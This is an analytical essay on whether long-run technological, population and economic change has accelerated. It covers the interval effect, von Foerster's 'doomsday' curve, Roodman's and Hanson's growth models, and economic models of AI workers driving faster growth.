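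Over long intervals, reversals cancel out, as when potters make thinner walls for a few decades and then thicker ones again. Artefacts also stop changing once they work well, since an arrowhead that gets too long won't fly. A dimension that drifted at random would give an exponent of −0.5, and one that fluctuated around a fixed size would give −1. Artefacts fall between the two, somewhat closer to random drift.

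Older rates tend to be measured over longer intervals, which makes the past look slower. In Perreault's data, rates from ten times as long ago are about 44% lower. He thinks the longer intervals could at least partly explain why material culture seems to change faster in recent periods.

Measurement error adds to the effect. Suppose arrowheads do not change, but one sample happens to average 1% longer than another. The apparent rate of change is about 10,000 darwins if the samples are a year apart, but about 10 if they are a thousand years apart. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, think this accounts for most of the interval effect in biology. Using 5,886 measurements of change in animals' body size, they shuffled the amounts of change at random among the time intervals. A curve fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% of the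 variation in the real rates, almost as much as the 86.9% explained by a curve fitted to the real data.

Their data did not include artefacts. Constant errors alone would give an exponent of −1, so the −0.6 for artefacts suggests that some real change builds up over time. But O'Meara and Beaulieu found in simulations that comparing an exponent with −1 is less reliable than their own method.

It is uncertain whether change in the earliest technology sped up at all. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *Are Changes in Rates of Technological Change Robust to Error?*, simulated archaeological records of the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. They allowed for errors in measuring technology, uncertain dates and the larger number of recent sites. Even where the raw data suggested a speeding-up, these allowances made its date and size much less certain.

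### Artefacts and animals over the same interval

Perreault made the comparison between artefacts and animals fair by using the same interval for both. Over one year, artefacts change about 1.5 times as fast as animals' bodies, and over a thousand years almost six times as fast. He also calculated the change per generation, assuming 20 years for humans and leaving out fossils, whose generation lengths are unknown. Artefacts changed faster than animals at every interval, including those shorter than a human generation. Assuming a human generation of 27 years would make the difference larger.

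Long before industry, therefore, people could change their tools faster than a species with the same generation length would be expected to change its body. The true difference may be larger than Perreault's figures show. When artefacts change abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the local people changed their habits or newcomers replaced them, so his sample probably misses some of the fastest changes.

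Armand Leroi and his colleagues also found that modern culture changes more slowly than most people would expect. Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) reports that the pop songs, nineteenth-century novels, medical articles and American cars they studied changed about as fast as animals such as Galápagos finches. Fashions moved back and forth around an average that shifted slowly. Perreault replied that the animals had generations of about a year, so matching their pace is fast for a species that lives as long as humans do. Leroi expects that computers would have changed far faster, but his team had no data on them.

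### Why ancient foragers seem to grow so slowly

Population growth shows the same effect. Living forager populations grow by 1–3% a year, while ancient ones are estimated to have grown by 0.04%, a gap anthropologists call the forager population paradox. A band that doubles in 35 years and then loses half its members in the next five grows by 2% a year for the first 35 years, but not at all over the full 40.

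Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether archaeologists could detect such swings. They simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years as people used up their food and the food supply recovered. During the booms, the population grew by 0.4–3% a year. They drew 5,000 dates from about 4,100 years of this history, added the errors of radiocarbon dating, and built a population curve from the result. The swings disappeared from the curve, which showed growth of 0.1% a year, close to the 0.07% a year by which the simulated environment became more productive. When they kept the environment constant, the curve was nearly flat, although the simulated population still boomed and crashed.

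The archaeological estimates of population growth also tend to be higher for shorter periods. Growth was 0.04% a year over 7,000 years in Wyoming and Colorado, but 0.2% over 500 years in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. In one Wyoming basin the estimate reached 0.31%, partly because the researchers had selected periods of growth. Many forager populations have exceeded today's world growth rate of 0.83%, so that rate is not unusual for a single year or decade. But growth near that rate has lasted unusually long and involved an unusually large number of people.

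### Lists of milestones

Some of the best-known evidence for acceleration comes from lists of major events. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone in the history of life and technology to the next, and the gaps shrank steadily towards the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the pattern as a hyperbolic curve with a finite-time singularity, a date at which the rate of change would become infinite.

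The data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who is more cautious about them. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he explains that he collected 14 lists, but not all of them were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Only one list came with dates for the whole period from the big bang to the internet. Kurzweil then counted an average of 13 of the lists as a fifteenth source.

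Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, compiled 128 milestones from several sources, including 25 suggestions from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He grouped them into 14 main milestones, from the control of fire to AI, using time bins that get wider further back. This widening alone tends to crowd the milestones towards the present, because events thousands of years apart can merge into one early milestone while recent events only decades apart stay separate.

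Modis then estimates how much complexity each milestone added to human society:

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔT is the time until the next milestone and I is the milestone's importance, which he assumes is the same for all 14. With I fixed, milestones that are closer together automatically add more complexity. If the recent ones mattered less than farming did, the acceleration would be smaller or might vanish.

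Memory creates a further bias. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* gives the example of a historian in 1525 looking back on printing in Europe (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to 48 + 24 + 12 + … = 96 years, so they should shrink to zero around 1540. The essay suggests that people may give the same space in memory to the last 80 years, the 80 before that, the 160 before that, and so on. Someone who remembers history this way will see events speeding up towards the present, whatever the date.

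Modis admits that fading memory could produce the pattern, but he thinks people are unlikely to forget the most important milestones. He also says that his fitted curve depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent to have been forgotten. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about forgetting, but it does not justify the widening bins or the equal weights. Six milestones in a few centuries are also little evidence of acceleration over 700,000 years.

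Extrapolating such patterns also gives poor predictions. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that the exponential trend implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. That year brought advances in AI, but not more milestones than the century that produced nuclear energy, the transistor and the internet.

*Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* points out that recent centuries also had more people to invent things. More inventors make technology change faster, so this part of the acceleration is real and not a measurement error. The paper proposes measuring how long technologies last before others replace them. This avoids counting milestones, but short-lived technologies from the distant past are the least likely to have left a trace, so this measure could also exaggerate the speeding-up.

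### Population over equal periods

A better check is to compare how much the world's population grew in successive periods of the same length. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses estimates that run from 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE to 8.062 billion in 2023. The table divides this span into four periods of about 3,000 years. The figures for 7000, 4000 and 1000 BCE come from the curve Yakovenko fitted to the estimates.

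| Period | Population at the end | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–7000 BCE | 11 million | 2.4-fold | 1.3 |
| 7000–4000 BCE | 33 million | 3.1-fold | 1.6 |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 116 million | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| 1000 BCE–2023 CE | 8,062 million | 70-fold | 6.1 |

Of the 10.8 population doublings, 3.8 came after 1693, when there were about 580 million people. Before then, the population took an average of 1,670 years to double, or 62 generations. Since then, it has taken an average of 87 years, or 3.2 generations.

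The interval effect does not undermine this last comparison, even though the two periods are 330 and nearly 12,000 years long. The earlier period contains 35 stretches of 330 years, and world population grew 129-fold over all of it. Population has grown 14-fold since 1693. If two earlier stretches had matched that growth, they would have multiplied the population 193-fold, so at most one can have matched it, unless world population also shrank a great deal at other times.

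The early population figures are uncertain. Tallavaara and Jørgensen note that researchers usually assume the prehistoric part of such curves instead of inferring it from data. Estimates of early world product rest mainly on the same figures, so they don't independently support the acceleration. But no plausible error could remove it. If the population had grown at a steady rate since 10,000 BCE, about 6.6 billion people would have been alive in 1693, more than eleven times the estimate.

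### Comparing farming with computing

Because of the interval effect, directly comparing a rate from one generation with an average over many is misleading. With Perreault's exponent, a rate measured over 27 years would typically be 16 times as high as one measured over 2,700 years even if nothing had sped up, so a smaller difference is not evidence of acceleration.

The difference between millet and computing is much larger. Millet yields rose by an average of 0.024 doublings per generation over 4,000 years. If Perreault's exponent also held for crops, the typical change within a single generation would have been about 20 times as large, or roughly half a doubling. Computing per dollar doubled about 22 times in the 27 years before 2006. Nobody knows whether yields follow the same exponent as arrowheads, but the correction would have to be more than 40 times larger to account for the difference.

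The interval effect also matters less for computing because the cost of computing has kept falling. A trait that changes steadily has the same rate over any interval, as *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* illustrates. From 1952 to 2006 the cost halved every 1.5 years on average, well within the range of the averages for separate decades. Starting from 1850 instead lengthens the average to 3.7 years, because the cost fell little before the 1940s.

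Periods of similar length can be compared without correction. Downey and colleagues estimate that when farming reached Europe, the population grew by 0.172% a year for about 420 years. World population has grown by 0.8% a year for the 330 years since 1693, nearly five times as fast.

Comparisons with the spread of AI among mathematicians are much weaker. The 40-day doubling time comes from only four months of data, whereas the ratio of farmers to foragers in eastern Iberia kept doubling for nearly two centuries. The nine-month doubling time for AI chip sales also comes from a short period, less than three years, or about a tenth of a generation.

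## Does the record show one accelerating curve or a series of steps?

Growth in population and output has sped up enormously over the last 12,000 years, and researchers have fitted two kinds of model to the record. In one, growth speeds up continuously because a larger population or economy grows faster than a smaller one. In the other, growth stays at one rate for thousands of years and then rises to a much higher one, as with the arrival of farming and industry. Figures from before about 1700 are too uncertain to show which is right. Growth since 2000 has been slower than either kind of model implied, though the step models came closer.

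### How a growth formula reaches infinity

Let y be the size of a population or of world product. Exponential and hyperbolic growth are both cases of one equation:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is s at any size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. Any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic.

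To solve the equation, collect the terms in y on one side, so that y^−(1+B) dy = s dt, and integrate from a starting size y₀:

y^−B = y₀^−B − sBt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(sB·y₀^B). As y^−B approaches zero, y grows without limit. The growth rate at the start is g = s·y₀^B, so the time left until the singularity is

t = 1/(Bg)

Bettencourt and colleagues' theory gives the same formula for cities, with β − 1 in place of B. Each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the one before. If B = 1 and growth starts at 1% a year, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, and the infinite series of doublings takes 100 years in total.

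### The date that passed in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that people are different. They can talk to each other and join forces, so a larger population may cope better with nature than a smaller one. The best fit was

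N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. The estimates typically lay about 7% from this curve. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to B = 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. They also worked out that Napoleon could have predicted the date of the singularity to within 30 years from the figures of his time, and Charlemagne to within 300.

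The year 2026.87 is Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko points out. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The table compares the formula at the middle of each year with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
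| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For 2025, the formula gives a population 16 times the real one. If the singularity is moved to 2032, the late end of the margin, and nothing else changes, the formula still gives 27 billion people.

World population fell below the curve only around 1993, later than people often suppose. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, dates the departure to 1961, but for the next three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. The growth rate fell behind earlier. By 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1% a year, which the world had reached in 1968 but, because of the demographic transition, never matched again. From 2002 it required more than 4% a year, which is above the reproductive ceiling, so the curve would have failed by then even if people had gone on having as many children as they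 could.

The estimates that von Foerster and colleagues used start only in the year 1. Yakovenko's longer series, which starts in 10,000 BCE, does not follow a single hyperbola. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially and doubled roughly every 1,940 years, or 72 generations. It then began to speed up gently, in a way that Yakovenko describes with

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. The first term gives exponential growth and dominates while N is small. The second is the hyperbolic term, which takes over as N rises. If this curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today and the singularity would come in the year 3130. Instead the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled around 1700, and from then until 2000 population followed a much steeper hyperbola with its singularity in 2030.

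Yakovenko thus confirms von Foerster's curve for three centuries, or 11 generations, and rejects it for the rest of history. He attributes the switch around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels. Such a sudden change in a curve's constants looks much like a step. He also forecast that population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but at the present growth rate of 0.83% a year it would have passed that number around the start of 2026.

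### Why more people might mean faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve its best-known explanation in 1993. Only one family can plough a given field, but any number of people can use the same idea at once. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, technique A improves at a rate proportional to the number of people:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = cN

In a Malthusian economy like the one Ashraf and Galor model, population (N) settles in proportion to the level of technology (A). N therefore grows at the same rate as A, which gives dN/dt = cN², the general equation with B = 1.

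Kremer estimated B from a population series that goes back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) cites two of his results, 1.03 and 1.22. Both are close to the theory's prediction, but they depend on the same early population figures as every other estimate.

Kremer also found something like a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World (Africa, Europe and Asia) and from each other. A larger region could support more people, who would have more ideas, so its technology and population density should have risen faster. By about 1500, the Old World had by far the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then, well behind them, Australia. Tasmanians had some of the simplest tools known, and the people of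 Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out.

This ranking is good evidence that population size matters, since the regions were out of contact for some 10,000 years. But there are only a few regions, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The ranking also fits a history of steps. If a larger population makes more attempts at farming or machinery, it will tend to reach the next step sooner, even if its growth stays constant between steps.

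### A curve with chance built in

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions knock growth off any smooth curve. Roodman built such accidents into the equation and applied it to world product. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, but the data still end in 2019. Put informally, the model is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

where δ is mostly a steady loss, such as techniques that people forget. The shocks come at every moment and their effects last. A plague that halves output also slows the growth that follows, because a smaller economy grows more slowly.

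Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using data from 10,000 BCE onwards. At that value, each doubling of world product takes about a third less time than the one before. To show the role of chance, he plots twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. In one, world product becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. The model's median date for this explosion is 1527 CE. When the model starts from actual world product in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that the explosion never comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

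Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity avoidable, but it hardly did. He does not take 2047 literally. The equation assumes that inventions spread instantly, that people never change how much they invest, and that natural resources don't run out. In a related simulation he added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable. Output might rise far beyond anything in the past, most plausibly through AI, or it might crash.

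He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and invests enough to raise all four inputs to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Four times the output allows four times the investment, so each input then rises by four units, to six, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first period and ninefold in the second. The standard models of economic growth avoid this only because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it. Roodman finds no equally simple reason why output per person in the richest countries has grown so steadily for two centuries.

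Roodman's point about theory is fair, but his own checks show that the smooth curve does not fully fit the data. He refitted the model to the data up to each date and compared the next observation with the range it predicted. World product in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories that started in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. Independent shocks should not cluster like this, so the Industrial Revolution was more than a chance fluctuation around a long-standing curve, at least if the curve has the form Roodman gave it.

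The predicted singularity also moves later as new data come in. Fitting the model to the same series only up to 2000 gives a median date of 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moves the median to 2047. Using De Long's estimates of world product up to 2000 gives a median of 2022.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson fitted a series of steps to much the same history. His paper describes world product over two million years as a combination of three exponential growth modes. The figures here come from the revision of 3 May 2000.

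| Growth mode | Doubling time | Generations per doubling | Largest part of the economy from | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8,300 | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 34 | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 0.23 | 2020 CE | over 9.2 |

Hanson thinks of each new mode as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. Most such sectors slow down because the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the rest so deeply that the whole economy begins to grow at the new sector's pace. He suspects that organised science was the sector that did this for industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double.

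To join two modes x and y, he uses a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is a plain sum. If a is very large, C is simply whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly from one to the other. If a is close to 0, the switch is slow. The growth rate of C shows why, because it is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates:

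g = w·g_y + (1 − w)·g_x, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The ratio of the weights, (y/x)^a, grows at a rate equal to a times the difference between the two growth rates. When a is small, the weight shifts slowly even if the new mode is growing much faster than the old one.

The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. Hanson attributes the high value to hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, a is only 0.094. He thinks farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industry made better tools for farms.

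Hanson calls the transition to farming sharp and the transition to industry smooth, but the farming transition took more years. With these values, farming's weight took about 2,400 years, or 89 generations, to rise from 10% to 90%. For industry, the same rise takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230. Farming's transition was sharp only by the standards of its time, because world product grew less than threefold while it lasted. Because industry's transition is gradual, world product was doubling only about every 15 years, even though the industrial mode doubles every 6.3. Hanson estimates that the world was only about halfway to the new rate in 2020. So even the step model contains a long, gradual acceleration during the two centuries with the best data.

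The average error of this fit is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the step model has eight adjustable constants (a starting level and a growth rate for each mode, and two values of a), while a simple hyperbola has at most three. Five more constants would improve the fit to almost any series, so the lower error is not decisive evidence for the step model.

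Hanson then asks what would happen if another step like the earlier ones occurred. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. A third ratio comes from the growth of animal brains, which he treats as the mode before hunting. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each ratio gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, so world product would double some 600 to 1,100 times in one human generation. A later abstract of Hanson's paper says more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

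The start date of the next growth mode is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson tested the method by fitting the model only to data up to 1900. This fit gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition 40 years too late, so it predicted a 22-fold rise in world product by 2000, when the actual rise was 37-fold.

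### Two models against the years since 2000

Growth since 2000 is a better test, because neither fit used it. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman. But Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, which multiplies growth between 1800 and 2000 by four. If that allowance continued at the same average pace, world product rose about 2.3-fold from 2000 to 2019. The table gives the growth each model's constants imply for those years.

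| | Growth of world product, 2000–2019 |
|---|---|
| Smooth curve from Roodman's data up to 2000 | 4.9-fold |
| Hanson's three modes joined by CES | 2.7-fold |
| Hanson's plain sum of four modes | 2.4-fold |
| Actual | 2.0-fold |
| Actual, with new kinds of goods | 2.3-fold |

The first row follows a curve with B = 0.595 that reaches infinity in 2031, the median date. Roodman's full model allows for slower paths, so it is not quite as wrong as this figure makes it look, but the step models still did clearly better. The most accurate forecast comes from the version Hanson liked less, which adds up four exponentials with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its last mode was fully dominant by 2000, so it predicted steady growth from then on. The CES version predicts a rising growth rate, which the world has not had since the 1960s.

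The forecast of doublings within weeks depends on which version of the model is used. The sum of four exponentials has more and smaller steps, and by the same reasoning it gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks to four years. At the slow end, world product would double about seven times in a generation, compared with nearly two at the present pace. That would be a great change, but each doubling would take a hundred times as long as one every two weeks.

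Nineteen years is also a short period for comparing theories that cover 12,000 years. A slowdown of less than two generations could be a pause in either a single accelerating curve or a series of steps.

### How much of the early record is guesswork?

The two patterns differ most in the farming era. Growth should have sped up noticeably between 10,000 BCE and 1500 if one curve runs through history, but stayed roughly constant once farming had taken over if farming was a single mode. Choosing between them therefore depends on estimates for a period long before anyone counted the world's people.

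World product in Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 prices. That is 4 million people times $400 a year each, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. The only other income estimates before 1500 are for the years 1 and 1000, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in the series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, a period that includes the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer. De Long's method shows income rising by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while the estimates that Roodman uses show it falling slightly.

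Population matters more because it accounts for most early growth. Many researchers, including Kremer and Roodman, take their figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published series seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. In a database built for climate research, the estimated margin of error is 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

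These margins are large enough to remove the acceleration within the farming era. In Roodman's series, population rises from 168 million in the year 1 to 438 million in 1500. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years as well, there would have been only about 280,000 people in 10,000 BCE. The series has 4 million, so growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it. But if the population in the year 1 was really 252 million, 50% higher, then growth to 1500 was slower, and projecting it backwards gives 6 million people in 10,000 BCE. That is more than the 4 million in the series, so growth would not have sped up.

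Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, bases much of his criticism of the curve on this weakness. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also estimated B from the population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, the value for exponential growth. The upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. So even if the data are accurate, they can't distinguish steady growth from a moderate acceleration.

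The step model's hunting mode is no better founded. Hanson rejected the older population figures for years before 10,000 BCE as "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer ones. One of these, half a million people around 750,000 BCE, appears to rest on an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the inhabited area in the original paper by its population density and got 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE. He wrote to the paper's author, Kenneth Weiss, who readily assumed there was a mistake.

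The interval effect must also explain at least part of the 250-fold jump in growth rate from hunting to farming. Hanson's hunting rate, about 0.0003% a year, is an average over nearly two million years of booms and crashes, while his farming rate of 0.08% covers less than 7,000 years. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado, measured over 7,000 years, grew more than a hundred times as fast as Hanson's hunters and about half as fast as his farmers.

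### One cause or several?

Garfinkel also doubts that one process, people having ideas, drove growth throughout history, as Kremer's theory requires. He thinks human evolution and climate may have mattered most among foragers. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and making small improvements that farmers found by practice. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research, none of which earlier societies had on any scale. Accidents also contributed to growth. Maize and potatoes from the Americas probably caused much of the population growth after 1500, which makes that period look like the start of a general acceleration.

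Garfinkel cites the historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution as an example. Growing trade raised wages in England, and high wages made it worth paying for machines that saved labour, which England had cheap coal to run. Once firms could profit from inventing machines, they began to invest in research, and growth became self-sustaining and spread abroad. In this account, the size of the world's population did not set off the change. Garfinkel concludes that a one-off transition explains the modern rise in growth at least as well as a curve that goes back to the first farmers, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is more likely.

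The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the single accelerating curve in a reply under Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but he regards the farming era as only about a third of the relevant evidence. Growth was certainly slower before farming than after it, and since 1500, where the data are best, it sped up over several centuries, a pattern that three plain exponentials fit badly. He also objected that the division into steps rests on historians' impressions of an agricultural and an industrial revolution. If their numbers are unreliable, he sees no reason to trust their sense of where one era ended and the next began. He argued that a curve that rises with random interruptions needs fewer assumptions than a series of steps.

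Christiano also argued that if seven different things sped up industrial growth and each changed in its own time, their combined effect should be gradual. A sudden step would need some reason for them to change together. He found such a reason only for farming, because the food people grow can increase quickly while the food they find does not, so total growth jumps once people grow more food than they find. Garfinkel answered that the changes behind industry did come within a few centuries of each other, and that some caused others, as in Allen's account. Neither could say exactly why the changes came together.

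Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly argues against a growth rate exactly proportional to size, where B is 1, although any B above 0 eventually leads to a singularity. He also asked for a step model with explicit assumptions about chance, because without them nobody can say how poorly the model must fit the data before it should be rejected. Still, he finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he takes seriously the possibility that the last episode is over.

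The two models are fairly similar over the whole record. World product doubled 8.9 times in Hanson's hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times in the transition to farming. For the farming mode and the transition to industry, the figures are 7.6 and 7.2. The growth rate therefore rose almost in proportion to the size of the economy, as it would on a smooth curve with B at about 0.9.

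If the steps continued, they would also lead to a singularity, as Roodman points out. If each new mode is 150 times faster than the last and lasts for nine doublings, a mode that doubles world product every two weeks would be over in 18 weeks, and all later modes combined would take less than a day. Hanson expects physical limits to stop growth long before that.

An accelerating curve and a repeating series of steps both imply that growth will speed up again, because on either view whatever sped it up before still operates. Two transitions, or three with the growth of animal brains, are very few from which to infer such a rule. If farming and industry had separate causes, we can learn almost nothing from their dates and speeds about whether or when a third transition will come. Christiano himself concludes from the record only that another acceleration may or may not happen, and he would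 look for signs of it in what new technology can do.

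## Could machines lift the limit that human reproduction sets on growth?

Machines could lift the limit if they can do the work of researchers and also multiply much faster than people. Economic models that assume both predict growth of 30% a year or more. They predict much slower growth if some essential part of the work still requires people and machines take it over slowly. So far, AI agents at one leading developer complete nearly half of the medium-length research tasks they are given, while productivity in the wider economy grows at an ordinary rate.

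### From researchers to growth

In Kremer's loop, more people produced more ideas, and more ideas led to more people. The loop broke when richer parents began having fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to about 1880 and notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since about 1900. If AI systems could replace people in most work, including research, the loop could resume in a new form. Ideas would raise output, output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas.

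Economists often describe the link between researchers and technology with a semi-endogenous growth model. Researchers produce the progress in such a model, but in the long run it can continue only if their number keeps growing:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = cS^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (in effect, the number of researchers) and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, from research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues covering 1930 to 2015. With these values, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only 32 times as fast. Once technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep improving it at the same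 rate.

For technology to grow steadily, S^λ has to grow at the same rate as A^β. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so it doubles once for every 3.2 doublings of research effort.

| Research effort | Technology doubles every | Generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 222 years | 8.2 |
| Grows 4% a year | 55 years | 2.1 |
| Doubles every year | 3.2 years | 0.12 |

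Research effort has grown by about 4% a year since 1930. That happens to equal the reproductive ceiling, but the number of researchers grew so fast because a rising share of people went into research. That share cannot rise forever, and once it stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population, which now grows by 0.83% a year.

The rates in the table take time to reach. Suppose technology is improving by 1.25% a year, the rate that 4% annual growth in research effort can sustain. If the number of human researchers then grows by 1% a year, technology will be 31% better after one generation, or 27 years. If AI workers do all the research instead, starting from the same total effort and doubling in number every year, technology will be about 100 times better. This second figure requires AI that can do everything a researcher does, and 27 doublings in a row would increase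 the number of AI workers 134-million-fold.

### When better technology means more workers

In a closed loop, the number of workers depends on technology. If a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by η%, then S is proportional to A^η, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λη − β). Growth therefore speeds up if λη is greater than β and slows down if λη is smaller. With λ and β as above, η has to exceed 3.2 for growth to speed up. Growth accelerates much more easily in Kremer's model, which leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas (λ and η are both 1, and β is 0).

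Output can accelerate even if research does not. In an ordinary economy, a firm that keeps adding machines runs out of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less output. If machines can also do the operators' work, doubling the number of machines doubles output. Suppose every 100 units of machinery produce 40 units of output a year, society reinvests half of that, and 10 units of machinery wear out. The stock then grows by 10% a year. If better technology raises output to 60 units, it grows by 20%. Any further progress raises the growth rate again, however hard the ideas were to find. Davidson reports that a wide range of growth models behave this way once capital can replace labour.

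Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out how large the effect might be. In his simplest model, output grows at the rate

g = (a + hn + mp) / (1 − k − m)

where a is the improvement in general technology, n the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights h, m and k describe how much production depends on human labour, on computers and on all other capital. Hanson takes a as 1% a year and n as 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p 34.7%.

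At first, human labour has a weight of 0.25, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5, and the formula gives growth of 4.3% a year. When machines can do every human job, labour's weight moves to computers, which then have a weight of 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, so world product doubles about every 18 months. One reason is that a quarter of production used to depend on an input that grew by 1.5% a year and now depends on one whose price halves every two years. The other is that people can now invest in additional workers, which makes the formula's denominator smaller.

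The doubling time rises to 27 months if some jobs stay human, for example because customers want a real person, and labour keeps a weight of 0.05. It would be about 22 months if all jobs were automated but computing per dollar doubled only every 2.4 years, the recent pace for AI supercomputers. Hanson calls his estimates conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate rather than speeding up as the economy grows. But firms in the model can build machines instantly, so the model cannot show how long the transition would take.

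The machine workers' economy is Malthusian. Their number more than doubles every year, faster than output grows, so output per worker falls and wages drop as fast as the price of computers. Humans might not be able to live on such wages, but they could still grow richer if they kept a constant share of the capital.

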